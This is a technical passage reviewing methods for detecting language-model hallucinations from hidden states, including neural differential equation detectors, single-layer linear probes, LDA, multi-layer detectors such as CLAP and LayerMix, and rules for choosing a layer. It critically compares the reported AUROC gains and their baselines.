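z(t+1) = z(t) + f(t, z(t)) (y(t+1) − y(t))

This is a recurrent network, like the GRU in Factoscope, but its input is the change in hidden state from one token to the next.

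Training requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the networks. Ordinary backpropagation would store every intermediate step of the solver. The adjoint method avoids this by solving a second differential equation backwards, from the end of the answer to the start. It tracks a(t) = ∂L/∂z(t), the effect of a small change in z at time t on the loss L, which follows

da/dt = −a(t)ᵀ ∂f/∂z

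A final integral of a(t)ᵀ ∂f/∂θ gives the gradient for the weights θ. The published formula for this integral has ∂f/∂z where it should have ∂f/∂θ, which is probably a misprint.

The networks are deep for such small datasets. The network f has 8 layers in the neural CDE and 10 in the others, and g has 4. Training takes about twice as long as for SAPLMA.

### Results on reworded statements and on questions

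Li and colleagues tested the detector on six language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They took Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences on four topics and asked GPT-4o to write the opposite of each with as few changes as possible. This gave 500 to 560 statements per topic. They also used 1,000 examples from each of four question-answering datasets, pairing the right and wrong answers that differed most in wording.

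The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models. MIND is a small network that reads the last token's hidden state and normally creates its own training labels. Probe@Exact is a logistic regression on the tokens that contain the answer, or on selected key words for the reworded statements.

| Dataset | SAPLMA | MIND | Probe@Exact | Neural ODE | Neural CDE | Neural SDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
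| Companies, reworded | 0.613 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 0.668 | 0.724 | 0.732 |
| Scientific facts, reworded | 0.611 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.649 | 0.733 | 0.734 |
| Cities, reworded | 0.635 | 0.654 | 0.653 | 0.745 | 0.772 | 0.803 |
| Inventions, reworded | 0.613 | 0.622 | 0.618 | 0.752 | 0.807 | 0.770 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.876 |
| TriviaQA | 0.823 | 0.819 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.844 | 0.831 |
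| HaluEval | 0.899 | 0.920 | 0.923 | 0.921 | 0.954 | 0.941 |
| Natural Questions | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.921 |

On the reworded statements, the neural CDE and SDE both lead SAPLMA by about 14 AUROC points, which matches the average gain that Li and colleagues report as "over 14%". Their lead over MIND, the strongest baseline on these statements, is nearly 13 points. The largest single gain over SAPLMA is 24.3 points, for the neural CDE on inventions with Gemma-2-9B.

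The advantage mostly disappears on the question-answering datasets. Li and colleagues put the difference from the probes there at less than 6%, which is true of the averages in the table, but some individual gaps are larger, such as 7.6 points between the neural SDE and SAPLMA on HaluEval with Alpaca-13B. The neural CDE is only about 1.5 points ahead of Probe@Exact on average. On TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7B, SAPLMA scored 0.875, ahead of the neural ODE (0.842) and the neural CDE (0.867) but slightly behind the neural SDE (0.883).

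Differences of this size could be due to chance. Li and colleagues trained SAPLMA on about three quarters of each dataset and tested it on the rest. If they split the data the same way for their own detector, each question-answering test set had about 250 answers, and an AUROC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 2 points. They also chose the network depth and number of PCA components using results on two of the datasets in the table, so the scores may be slightly too high.

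The large gain on the reworded statements is much harder to explain by chance. It fits the argument about errors in the middle of a sentence, but other results fit less well. Probe@Exact reads the key words but scored only about 1 point more than SAPLMA, so reading the right tokens was not enough. The neural SDE matched the neural CDE, although only the neural CDE, as printed, takes in the tokens one by one. The two also differ in ways other than their input, so better-behaved training could account for part of the gain. If GPT-4o mostly made true statements false by adding a word such as "doesn't", a detector that sees every token could also have learned to react to that word.

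The baselines were not especially strong either. In this study SAPLMA's network had hidden layers four times as wide as in the original, which gave it nearly 5 million weights for Llama-2-7B, and it was trained on only about 400 statements per topic. Overfitting may have held it back, though Probe@Exact, with a few thousand weights, did no better than MIND.

Li and colleagues also do not compare their method with any other trained network that reads the whole sequence. They cite studies in which neural differential equations beat recurrent networks on other kinds of sequence. A GRU over the same hidden states, or a probe on the average of those states, would show whether the gain here comes from the equations or from reading more tokens.

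### Reading a different layer

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on company statements with hidden states from other layers of Vicuna-13B, which has 40 layers. Each row of the table represents a separate detector that reads only that row's layer.

| Layer | SAPLMA | Neural ODE | Neural CDE | Neural SDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.694 | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.736 |
| 20 | 0.705 | 0.739 | 0.817 | 0.738 |
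| 24 | 0.710 | 0.740 | 0.802 | 0.724 |
| 28 | 0.681 | 0.724 | 0.789 | 0.740 |
| Last | 0.682 | 0.729 | 0.798 | 0.723 |

The neural CDE scores between 0.789 and 0.817 whichever layer it reads. Its worst layer beats SAPLMA's best by about 8 points, so on this dataset, how the detector uses the tokens matters far more than which layer it reads. SAPLMA's scores also vary by only about 3 points across layers, much less than the 12 points that Azaria and Mitchell found on Llama-2-7b. The experiment covers only one model and one topic, and it doesn't test whether combining layers would improve on following the tokens at a single layer.

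### What an equation over the layers would need

A neural CDE could instead use the layer as its time variable, with most of the method unchanged. The curve Y would pass through one token's hidden states at successive layers, and the CDE would process it from the first layer to the last. The designer would have to choose a token, average over tokens or run one equation per token. The network f would also have to change with depth, because each layer of the language model has its own weights.

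Predicting the hidden states would be harder than reading them. A token's update depends on the other tokens through attention, so its state at one layer is not enough to determine its state at the next. For a 20-token answer from a model of width 4,096, the full state at each layer has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. A simple model may still work well. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) finds that a linear model captures the step from one layer to the next well, which suggests that most layers are nearly linear. A detector could then fit one linear model to correct answers and another to hallucinated ones, and check which one better predicts a new answer. *Koopman Subspaces* compares topics and does not test this. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) fits separate models to correct and hallucinated outputs, but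 its time steps are again tokens, and it uses embeddings of the output text without access to the hidden states.

An equation over the layers would also have a stronger baseline to beat. Answers differ in length, so a detector that reads tokens has to handle sequences of any length, which a differential equation can do. In a given model, every answer passes through the same number of layers, so a linear classifier can take all of them joined together. In the CLAP ablation, that classifier was the best way to use all the layers. An equation would have to improve on it by using fewer parameters or by working on models with different numbers of layers.

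No detector published by October 2026 appears to integrate a differential equation over the layers, though a little-known one may exist. Several detectors treat the layers as a path without solving an equation.

The simplest methods use hand-designed measures of the path through the layers. *The Geometry of Truth* (2025) assumes that factual content moves smoothly towards the meaning of the true statement, while hallucinated content oscillates and drifts away. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) tested measures of this kind more broadly, computing the length of each layer's update (velocity), how it changes from layer to layer (acceleration), how sharply successive updates turn (curvature) and the total distance travelled. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, velocity was the best of these, but none consistently matched the language model's own accuracy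 when it chose the most probable answer. This agrees with the weak and unstable results for the single cosine distance in *PARALLAX*. Directional curvature needs care, because its formula gives the highest value when two updates point the same way, while the text associates high values with abrupt turns.

Damirchi and colleagues therefore trained a network on the updates themselves. They took every layer's update for the first token, then for the second, and so on, and fed the sequence to an LSTM, a recurrent network similar to a GRU. A 20-token text in a 32-layer model gives 640 vectors. The sequence covers both layers and tokens, but it jumps at the end of each token from the last layer's update back to the first layer's, so a smooth equation would fit it poorly. They report that the detector beat conventional probes. It judges candidate answers to a question, which are easier to label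 than free text.

In *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026) keep much less of each update. At each layer, they look only at directions that separate the model's current top token from its closest competitors. They record how far the hidden state moves in those directions, how much it turns and how the directions drift, then pass these numbers to a small GRU. The detector can also identify the token and layer where the movement looked abnormal. The language model then regenerates the text from that token with the abnormal step limited.

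*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) looks for errors in single steps of a longer argument. At each layer, it averages the hidden states of the tokens in a step, which gives one path through the layers for each step. When the paths are reduced to two dimensions, those of correct and faulty steps separate, and *PULSE* attributes this to the sequence of layers rather than to any single layer. A two-dimensional plot is limited evidence for that claim, because a single layer may separate the steps in directions that the plot leaves out.

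Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, borrow the theory of stability. They treat the layers as steps of a dynamical system and suppose that facts the model knows sit in stable regions, where a small disturbance does not change the answer, while hallucinations arise near the edges of those regions. Their probe reads three layers together with δ, the size of a disturbance to the hidden states, and outputs a confidence V that the answer is factual. Besides the usual classification loss, training adds a penalty

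max(0, ∂V/∂δ)

which is positive whenever confidence rises as the disturbance grows.

In stability theory, a Lyapunov function has to decrease as the system moves forward in time, but the condition here concerns the size of the disturbance, so the loss does not treat layers as time. Luan and colleagues compared the probe with one trained without the stability penalty, on four language models and four datasets. The probe with the penalty scored higher in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by about 2.3 points on average. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores the share of positive examples instead of 0.5, so they are not comparable with the AUROC values above. The gains were largest on TriviaQA, at 2 to 8 points, and were under 1 point for all four models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

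## The case for one well-chosen layer, and matched comparisons

Luan and colleagues also compared their three-layer probe with single-layer probes, and it beat the best of these by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points on every model. Other researchers who make this comparison often find a gain of a fraction of a point, or none. These researchers argue that one layer already holds nearly everything a classifier can use. They think the hidden states of hallucinated answers lie, on average, to one side of those of correct answers, and that a linear probe on a good middle layer detects this shift. Extra layers mostly repeat it, because each layer only adds an update to the vector it receives.

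### The shift between two averages

At one layer, let μ₀ be the average hidden state of the correct answers in the training set and μ₁ the average for the hallucinated ones. The mean-shift direction is

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

and the simplest probe gives an answer with hidden state x the score δ · x. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing in *The Geometry of Truth*, a 2023 paper that is separate from the 2025 one of the same title. The probe has nothing to learn apart from the two averages.

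It also ignores how hidden states vary among answers with the same label. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for that variation:

w = Σ⁻¹ δ

Here Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, which describes how much each number in the hidden state varies and which numbers vary together. The direction w maximizes the ratio of (w · δ)², the squared gap between the two averages along w, to wᵀΣw, the variance within a group along w.

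Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The first averages 0 for correct answers and 1 for hallucinated ones. The second averages 0 for both, but within each group its correlation with the first is 0.9. The mean shift is (1, 0), so the simple probe reads only the first number and has an AUROC of 0.76. LDA gives w in the direction (1, −0.9), with an AUROC of 0.95. The second number is useless alone, but it shares most of the first number's noise, so subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first cancels most of that noise.

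Estimating Σ is the hard part. For a model of width 4,096 it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer training answers than dimensions the estimate has no inverse. Shrinkage solves this by mixing the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix:

Σ′ = (1 − λ) Σ + λ s I

where s is the average variance and λ lies between 0 and 1. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, reaches a similar result without estimating Σ at all.

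### How much the shift explains

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (EMNLP 2026), Lee, Seo and Lim measured how well each of these classifiers detects hallucinations. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The datasets supply both the right and the wrong answers, and the language model only reads them. The probes take the last token's hidden state. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

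| Classifier on one layer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean-shift direction only | 0.834 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean shift | 0.499 |

LDA with shrinkage uses only the two averages and the shared covariance, yet it closes 73% of the gap between the mean-shift direction and the best logistic regression. The account therefore holds up well for a linear probe on one layer, but less well for the single direction, which ranks about 17% of pairs wrongly versus about 5% for the penalised regression.

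The last row follows from the arithmetic, although Lee and colleagues take it as proof that the mean shift is necessary. Removing δ gives both groups the same average, and a logistic regression on two groups with equal averages does best with all its weights at zero. In the toy example, removing the first number leaves only the second, with an AUROC of 0.5, although the mean shift alone had reached only 0.76 out of a possible 0.95. The test would give chance whether δ carried most of the signal or a small part of it.

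An intervention on Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence that the direction matters. Lee and colleagues added multiples of δ to the hidden state at layer 18 while the model answered multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions. Accuracy varied by 5.8 points across the strengths they tried. At a strength of 2, accuracy was higher than with any of ten random directions when δ had one sign, and lower than with any of them when the sign was reversed. They call this a pilot, since it covers one model and one dataset.

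In other studies too, a linear classifier is usually enough. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks on 12 combinations of model and dataset, each at its best layer, and the two never differ by more than 0.01 AUROC. In the experiments of *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and a linear SVM beat a neural network, and accuracy peaked in the middle layers. The main exception is Liang and Wang's *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), where, according to Lee and colleagues, neural networks beat linear probes on a task that requires judging individual tokens in free text.

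It is less settled whether one direction is enough. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B a single direction carries the truth value of statements about facts the model knows, and that adding dimensions does not improve the separation. The study also measured how strongly the model commits to a statement across its layers. This measure grew from 2.83 to 5.91 for true statements and from 2.65 to 5.86 for false ones, which contradicts Factoscope's premise that the model wavers more on false statements. *Truth is Universal* finds two dimensions once the data include negated statements, and adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations does not raise that number. This finding counts against a single direction, but a linear probe on one layer can read both dimensions.

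A more serious limit is that the ready-made answers may not resemble the model's own mistakes. In a small test, Lee and colleagues labelled 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to TruthfulQA questions. On these answers, the mean-shift direction from the ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.477, no better than guessing. It was also almost perpendicular to the direction computed from the model's own answers. The AUROC of 0.952 therefore applies to answers the model reads, not to answers it writes. A probe trained on the model's own answers might still work well, but this test did not measure that.

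### LayerMix and CLAP on the same hidden states

Lee and colleagues also built a detector called LayerMix, which uses several layers but does not assume that every layer is useful. It

1. scores each layer by cross-validation, training a penalised logistic regression on four fifths of the training data and testing it on the rest, five times over;
2. keeps the five layers with the best average scores, which usually sit next to each other;
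3. trains one logistic regression per chosen layer and averages their five predicted probabilities.

They ran the released code for CLAP, the detector that combines every layer with attention, on the same hidden states. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the three language models.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 |
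| Logistic regression, middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 |
| Logistic regression, oracle layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 |
| SAPLMA, oracle layer | 0.908 | 0.930 | 0.918 |
| CLAP | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.935 |
| Average of the probes on all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 |

CLAP beats the last-layer probe by about 1 point on average, similar to the leads Suresh and colleagues reported over the same kind of baseline. But a probe on the middle layer, which needs no tuning, does at least as well as CLAP on every dataset and about 1.3 points better on average. Much of CLAP's original advantage may therefore come from comparing it with a last-layer probe. This comparison is also imperfect, because CLAP trained on two thirds of the data in each round while the other detectors trained on four fifths, and because CLAP was designed for answers that the language model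 writes itself. According to Lee and colleagues, the released code includes the positional encoding that the CLAP paper leaves out.

SAPLMA and the oracle-layer logistic regression read the same hidden states, but SAPLMA scores about 3 points lower. A separate network with 256 units matched the logistic regression to within 0.002 on all nine combinations. SAPLMA's lower score therefore seems to come from its design or training, and any detector compared with it starts with an advantage.

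LayerMix averages 0.954, against 0.952 for the oracle layer. Lee and colleagues present LayerMix as valuable because it removes the need to know the oracle layer, and its performance matched or came close to that layer's on most of 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. However, the paper has no separate result for a single layer chosen by cross-validation, and its single-layer row is labelled "oracle". Cross-validation may therefore account for most of LayerMix's performance, with averaging adding very little.

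Averaging the probes on all layers scores 2.4 points below the oracle layer on TruthfulQA but is marginally the best method on FaithDial. *HalluTracer* (2026) reports more favourable results for equal weights. Its detector averages the raw scores of one probe per layer before the model writes an answer, and detection improves as more layers are included. Across 18 combinations, the plain average stays within 0.72 AUROC points of a discriminant that learns the best weight for each layer. The two studies disagree on whether including weak layers does harm, but both find that learning layer weights, the main thing CLAP's attention adds, helps little.

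### The twelve alternatives

Besides CLAP, Lee and colleagues compared the penalised logistic regression with twelve designs of their own, several of which read many layers. Eleven of these scored between 0.680 and 0.890 on the datasets they were trained on. The twelfth has no such score because it aligns the hidden states of one dataset with those of another.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with CLAP. A logistic regression trained on the joined hidden states from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model scored 0.870, while the middle layer alone scored 0.941. A linear classifier on all three layers could match the middle layer by ignoring the other two, so the 7-point loss must come from how it was fitted. It used the same penalty strength as the single-layer probe on three times as many inputs, and Lee and colleagues do not report tuning the penalty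 separately. In the CLAP ablation, by contrast, joining all 32 layers worked best.

The ICR Probe results need similar care. Lee and colleagues replaced the probe's ICR scores with the length ratios and cosine similarities between neighbouring layers' hidden states, and left out attention. This version scored 0.798, while ICR Probe scored 0.578 in their main comparison. They say they do not question ICR Probe's published results, which come from a different setting.

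One of the twelve, NODE-Probe, is close to the missing differential equation over the layers. Lee and colleagues describe it as inspired by neural differential equations, with the layers as time steps, and it scored 0.890, the best of the eleven. But the only settings they list are for a two-layer network with 128 units, with no solver, so it may not integrate an equation.

### One layer in larger and simpler experiments

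The clearest test on a language model's own answers is *Hallucination Detection via Internal Representations*, which accompanies a public dataset from krogoldAI. The dataset's 145,169 answers cover six source datasets and all come from Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410, a 36-layer model. The answers were mostly labeled by a judge model, and 32.2% are labeled as hallucinations. The detector averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens and passes the result to XGBoost, a classifier built from many small decision trees. Layer 16 performed best on validation data.

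| Input | Numbers per answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 | 4,096 | 0.9104 |
| Layers 15 and 16 | 8,192 | 0.9099 |
| Layers 15, 16 and 18 | 12,288 | 0.9129 |
| Attention statistics | 384 | 0.8846 |

In the Ministral study, adding two layers gained 0.25 points, about one standard error for a test set of roughly 21,800 answers. The study concludes that the signal is concentrated in the middle layers rather than distributed across the network, whereas Lee and colleagues describe it as distributed across a band of layers. Both sets of numbers fit the explanation that neighbouring layers hold nearly the same information, so any one of them is enough. The Ministral study combined only nearby layers, which are the most likely to overlap, so it doesn't show whether adding layer 30 to layer 16 would help.

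O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, used a linear probe to detect text that contradicts a source passage or lacks support in it. A separate language model, the observer, reads the passage and the text, so the detector does not need access to the model that wrote the text. The probe is a logistic regression on the observer's activations at the final full stop, at one layer. They chose the layer by validation within the training data.

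The probe scored higher than Lookback Lens on both news summaries and ContraTales. Lookback Lens measures how much each attention head attends to the source passage instead of the new text, and joins these ratios from every head and layer. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated texts that the detector flags). On news summaries, the probe reached 0.97 to 0.99, 5 to 8 points above Lookback Lens. On ContraTales, a set of stories whose last sentence may contradict the rest, such as a bald character going for a haircut, the probe scored 0.75 and Lookback Lens 0.48.

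This shows that hidden states from one good layer can beat features from every layer if those features discard enough information. It does not compare hidden states from one layer with hidden states from all layers. The choice of layer also mattered little on one of the news datasets. With the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B as the observer, F1 reached 0.98 by layer 17 and stayed above 0.95 through layer 37.

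*Grounding Probes* (2026) also uses observer models, and its results show how much a probe's settings can change its score. Reading the final layer instead of a selected one lowered AUROC by 5.4 to 7.8 points. Averaging over the answer's tokens scored 10.0 to 12.3 points higher than reading one position, even when each method used its own best layer. A better choice of penalty produced the whole gain that had seemed to come from projecting the hidden states onto fewer dimensions, without that step.

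A penalty or a smaller input can affect a probe's score even within one layer. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a logistic regression on all the feed-forward neurons of the best layer scored 0.769 for the medical model BioMistral-7B, while one on a random 500 of those neurons scored 0.807. The random subset also scored higher on the other three models, by 1 to 4 points. If a single layer already has more inputs than the probe can use well, joining 32 layers without a stronger penalty may easily lower the score.

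### Five probes without a single-layer baseline

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, April 2026) looks at first like a matched comparison of simple and complex designs. The researchers trained five detectors on answers that Llama-2-7B wrote to SQuAD questions, including questions that cannot be answered from the passage. Another language model, Mistral-7B, supplied the labels. The table gives the AUROC on 5,000 held-out answers and on 10,000 answers from the development data.

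| Detector | How it combines the hidden states | Held-out | Development data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeMLP | averages all layers and tokens into one vector | 0.744 | 0.953 |
| LayerWiseMLP | averages the tokens, scores each layer and adds the scores | 0.807 | 0.866 |
| CrossLayerTransformer | attention over every pair of layer and token | 0.849 | 0.926 |
| HierarchicalTransformer | attention over tokens within each layer, then over layers | 0.858 | 0.895 |
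| CrossLayerAttentionTransformerV2 | attention over layers at each token, then over tokens | 0.829 | 0.919 |

All five detectors read every layer, so the study neither supports nor refutes the case for using one layer. The transformers beat the simplest detector by 9 to 11 points, but that detector averages early and late layers together, so it doesn't test how well a single layer would do. Its score also fell by 21 points between the development data and the held-out answers, far more than any other detector's, so overfitting explains at least part of its low score. An obvious comparison to add is a penalised logistic regression on a middle layer.

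The gain that Salehmohamed and colleagues report could come from the tokens alone, though they read their results as evidence that the signal is spread over both layers and tokens. In the neural differential equation study, following the tokens at a single layer helped more than moving between layers.

### Does reading every layer save the choice?

If one layer is enough, researchers still have to find it, and studies disagree about where it is. Lee and colleagues found it at layers 12 to 14 for Llama-3.1-8B, 14 to 16 for Mistral-7B and 18 for Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the dataset. Vankadaru and colleagues found it at layers 10, 14, 15 and 17 for their four models. The range is wider in *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which places the best layer 9% of the way through GPT-2 Small, 25% through Pythia-6.9B and 85% through Qwen2.5-7B. The best layer also varies by task. *Prompt Embedding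 Probes (PEP)* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3 just before they began to answer, and the median best layer was 58% of the way through for trivia questions, 69% for school mathematics and 83% for medical questions.

This variation is the best argument against using only one layer. A detector that reads every layer might remove the need to choose one, even where it doesn't improve accuracy. The benefit depends on how hard that choice is.

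Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, tested several ways of making it. They call training a probe at every candidate layer impractical because of the cost, and propose a rule that trains no probes. The rule uses the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. To estimate it, they find each answer's two nearest neighbours among the other answers' hidden states, at distances r₁ and r₂, and compute

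μ = r₂ / r₁

In d dimensions, the ratio μ of an answer's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest has the density d μ^−(d+1), so the chance that μ exceeds 2 is 2^−d. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the answers in one dimension, but for only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Fitting d to the observed ratios gives the layer's intrinsic dimension.

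The estimate typically peaks once in the middle layers and again, often higher, near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the middle peak reflects the meaning of the text and the late one reflects surface detail the model needs to predict the next token. Their rule, FEPoID, takes the first peak, unless the dimension keeps rising over the next few layers. The table compares FEPoID with alternatives by the average AUROC of a small neural network at the chosen layer, over five question-answering datasets or two summarisation datasets. The last column gives the time to score all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

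| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 | 10 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 | 30 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 | 10 |
| Most consistent gradients | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 | 58 |

Training a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss took about 30 seconds once the hidden states were available. On questions, the selected probe matched FEPoID for Llama and trailed it by less than 1 point for Mistral. The short training time makes it hard to call this search impractical. It also weakens the argument that an all-layer detector saves labour, since training one requires extracting the hidden states of every layer too.

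Choosing a layer was harder on summaries, where selecting by validation loss scored 2 and 6 points below FEPoID. The validation sets had only 800 to 1,000 examples, and the loss is an imperfect guide because it penalises overconfidence even when the ranking, and hence AUROC, is unchanged. LayerMix ranks layers by cross-validated AUROC on all the training data, a method that Wang and colleagues did not test. FEPoID also has a setting for how many layers it looks ahead, which was 7 for most models and 3 for the smallest. Liang and Wang's *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* instead uses a Bayesian search that tries only some of the layers.

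The choice of which token to read made a much larger difference than the choice between good layer-selection rules. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often continued after answering, repeating itself or changing the subject. When Wang and colleagues read the last token of the first sentence instead of the last token of the whole output, the average AUROC with FEPoID rose from 0.725 to 0.875. For Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence, it rose from 0.853 to 0.869. An all-layer detector that read only the last token of Llama's output would have had the same problem as a single-layer probe.

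Reading several layers could still help when one detector has to handle very different kinds of questions, because the best layer for trivia may be poor for medicine. The Ministral study comes closest to testing this. It trained one detector on six datasets together, and a single layer did nearly as well as three. A stronger test would combine distant layers and report results for each kind of question separately.

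### The baselines behind the reported gains

Whether an all-layer detector appears better depends heavily on the single-layer probe it is compared with. The table lists these baseline probes and three detectors that read only three to five layers. A positive gain means the detector beat the baseline.

| Detector | Layer and token of the single-layer baseline | Was the layer tuned? | Gain over the baseline |
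|---|---|---|---|
| Factoscope | one layer, in two versions | unclear | 8 to 17 accuracy points over the better one |
| ICR Probe | SAPLMA on unnamed "specific layers" | unclear | about 2.5 AUROC points on average |
| TriLens | SAPLMA on unnamed "selected layers" | unclear | about 14 AUROC points on average |
| CLAP | last layer, one token | no | 0.1 to 1.6 AUROC points |
| CLAP, run by Lee and colleagues | oracle layer, last token | yes, on the test data | −2.4 AUROC points |
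| ACT-ViT | one layer and one token | unclear | ahead on 15 combinations of model and dataset |
| MultiHaluDet | SAPLMA on the last layer | no | 9 to 18 AUROC points |
| PoP | layer 24, the best single layer | yes | 8.7 AUROC points, on about 123 questions |
| HierarchicalTransformer | none | – | – |
| May DRIFT (four layers) | layer chosen by cross-validation, last token | yes | 0 on HaluBench, −3.7 AUROC points on TruthfulQA |
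| Lyapunov probe (three layers) | best single layer | yes | 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points |
| LayerMix (five layers) | oracle layer, last token | yes, on the test data | 0.2 AUROC points |

The gains tend to be smaller where the baseline's layer was tuned, with PoP as the main exception. But the last column is a poor way to rank the detectors, because each gain depends on the baseline. On the same data and with the same predictions, LayerMix leads the oracle layer by 0.2 points, the middle layer by 1.3, SAPLMA by about 3.5 and the last layer by 3.8. If Lee and colleagues had reported only the lead over the last layer, LayerMix would seem to have a larger advantage than ICR Probe. CLAP wins slightly in one of its two rows and clearly loses in the other.

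Factoscope's gain is also in accuracy, which can't be converted to AUROC without the individual scores. Even gains in AUROC are hard to compare when they start from different levels. Going from 0.95 to 0.96 corrects a fifth of the wrongly ranked pairs, while going from 0.70 to 0.71 corrects one in thirty. And a baseline that is weak on one dataset may be strong on another.

Most rows differ in features, tokens or classifier as well as in the number of layers. The cleanest comparisons keep the tokens and the classifier fixed and add only layers. In these, the gain is 0.25 points in the Ministral study, 0.2 in LayerMix, and between 1 and 2 points over the best single layer in the ablation of the May DRIFT.

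## What the labels may have taught the classifiers

A detector trained on labelled answers learns whatever separates those labelled true from those labelled false. This may be whether an answer is true, but it may also be something that correlates with the label in that dataset, such as the answer's length, its style or the difficulty of the question. A test set built by the same rule has the same correlation, so a high AUROC on it cannot rule this out. If such a cue is easier to read from many layers than from one, it could explain some of the gains of all-layer classifiers over single-layer probes.

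### Supplied texts and the model's own answers

In some studies the language model reads a true or false text that someone else wrote. In others it answers a question itself, and the researchers then decide whether the answer is right.

| Study | Text the detector judges | What counts as a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (Factoscope) | the model's own next word | the first word does not match the fact |
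| Suresh and colleagues (CLAP), TriviaQA and Natural Questions | own answers | word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-1) below 0.3 |
| Suresh and colleagues (CLAP), StrategyQA | own answers | the final yes or no is wrong |
| Zhang and colleagues (ICR Probe) | own answers, unclear for HaluEval | labels from "annotated hallucination datasets" |
| Salehmohamed and colleagues (five probes) | own answers | verdict of Mistral-7B |
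| Sharma and colleagues (LOTUS) | own answers | low word overlap and low learned similarity |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues (January DRIFT) | own answers | verdict of GPT-4o |
| *HD-NDEs*, reworded statements | supplied | false member of a pair that GPT-4o completed |
| *HD-NDEs*, questions | supplied | wrong answer of the pair that differs most in spelling |
| Alvi and colleagues (MultiHaluDet), TriviaQA | supplied | answer written by Gemma-2-2B |
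| Lee and colleagues (LayerMix) | supplied | the dataset's own wrong answers |

When a dataset has one right and one wrong answer to every question, a detector can't use question difficulty to tell them apart. A detector that saw only the question would score both answers the same, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. But the right and wrong answers often come from different authors, so a detector can use differences in style.

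When a model generates all the answers itself, differences in authorship can't predict the label. But if each question has only one answer, the question's difficulty alone may predict the label. The rule researchers use to decide which answers are right can also introduce cues.

Ready-made answers and answers the model writes itself may not involve the same signal. In a small test by Lee and colleagues, the direction that separated right from wrong ready-made answers did no better than guessing on the model's own answers.

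### Small edits and large differences in spelling

GPT-4o's small edits to the statements in *HD-NDEs* keep length and style nearly constant, which is a strength. An added word such as "doesn't" could still reveal the label. But if half the original sentences were false, negating them would make them true, so the added word would mostly stop predicting the label.

Li and colleagues also asked each language model directly whether the statements were correct. Across six models and four topics, this method's AUROC was between 0.476 and 0.573, close to guessing, while two of the three versions of the differential-equation detector averaged above 0.7 on every topic. The hidden states may hold knowledge that the models fail to use when asked, or the detectors may have learned how GPT-4o writes opposites. A classifier that sees only the words of each statement would help to distinguish these explanations,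 but the results include no such baseline.

The question-answering data come from the reverse procedure. For each question, Li and colleagues chose the pair of right and wrong answers with the greatest Levenshtein distance between them, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. This distance can never be smaller than the difference in length. Turning "Canberra" into "Sydney" takes at most 8 edits, but turning it into "It is Sydney, the largest city in the country" takes at least 37, because the sentence is 37 characters longer. The rule would therefore pick the long sentence, and in general it favours pairs of unequal length. If the wrong answer is usually longer, a detector can do well by measuring length.

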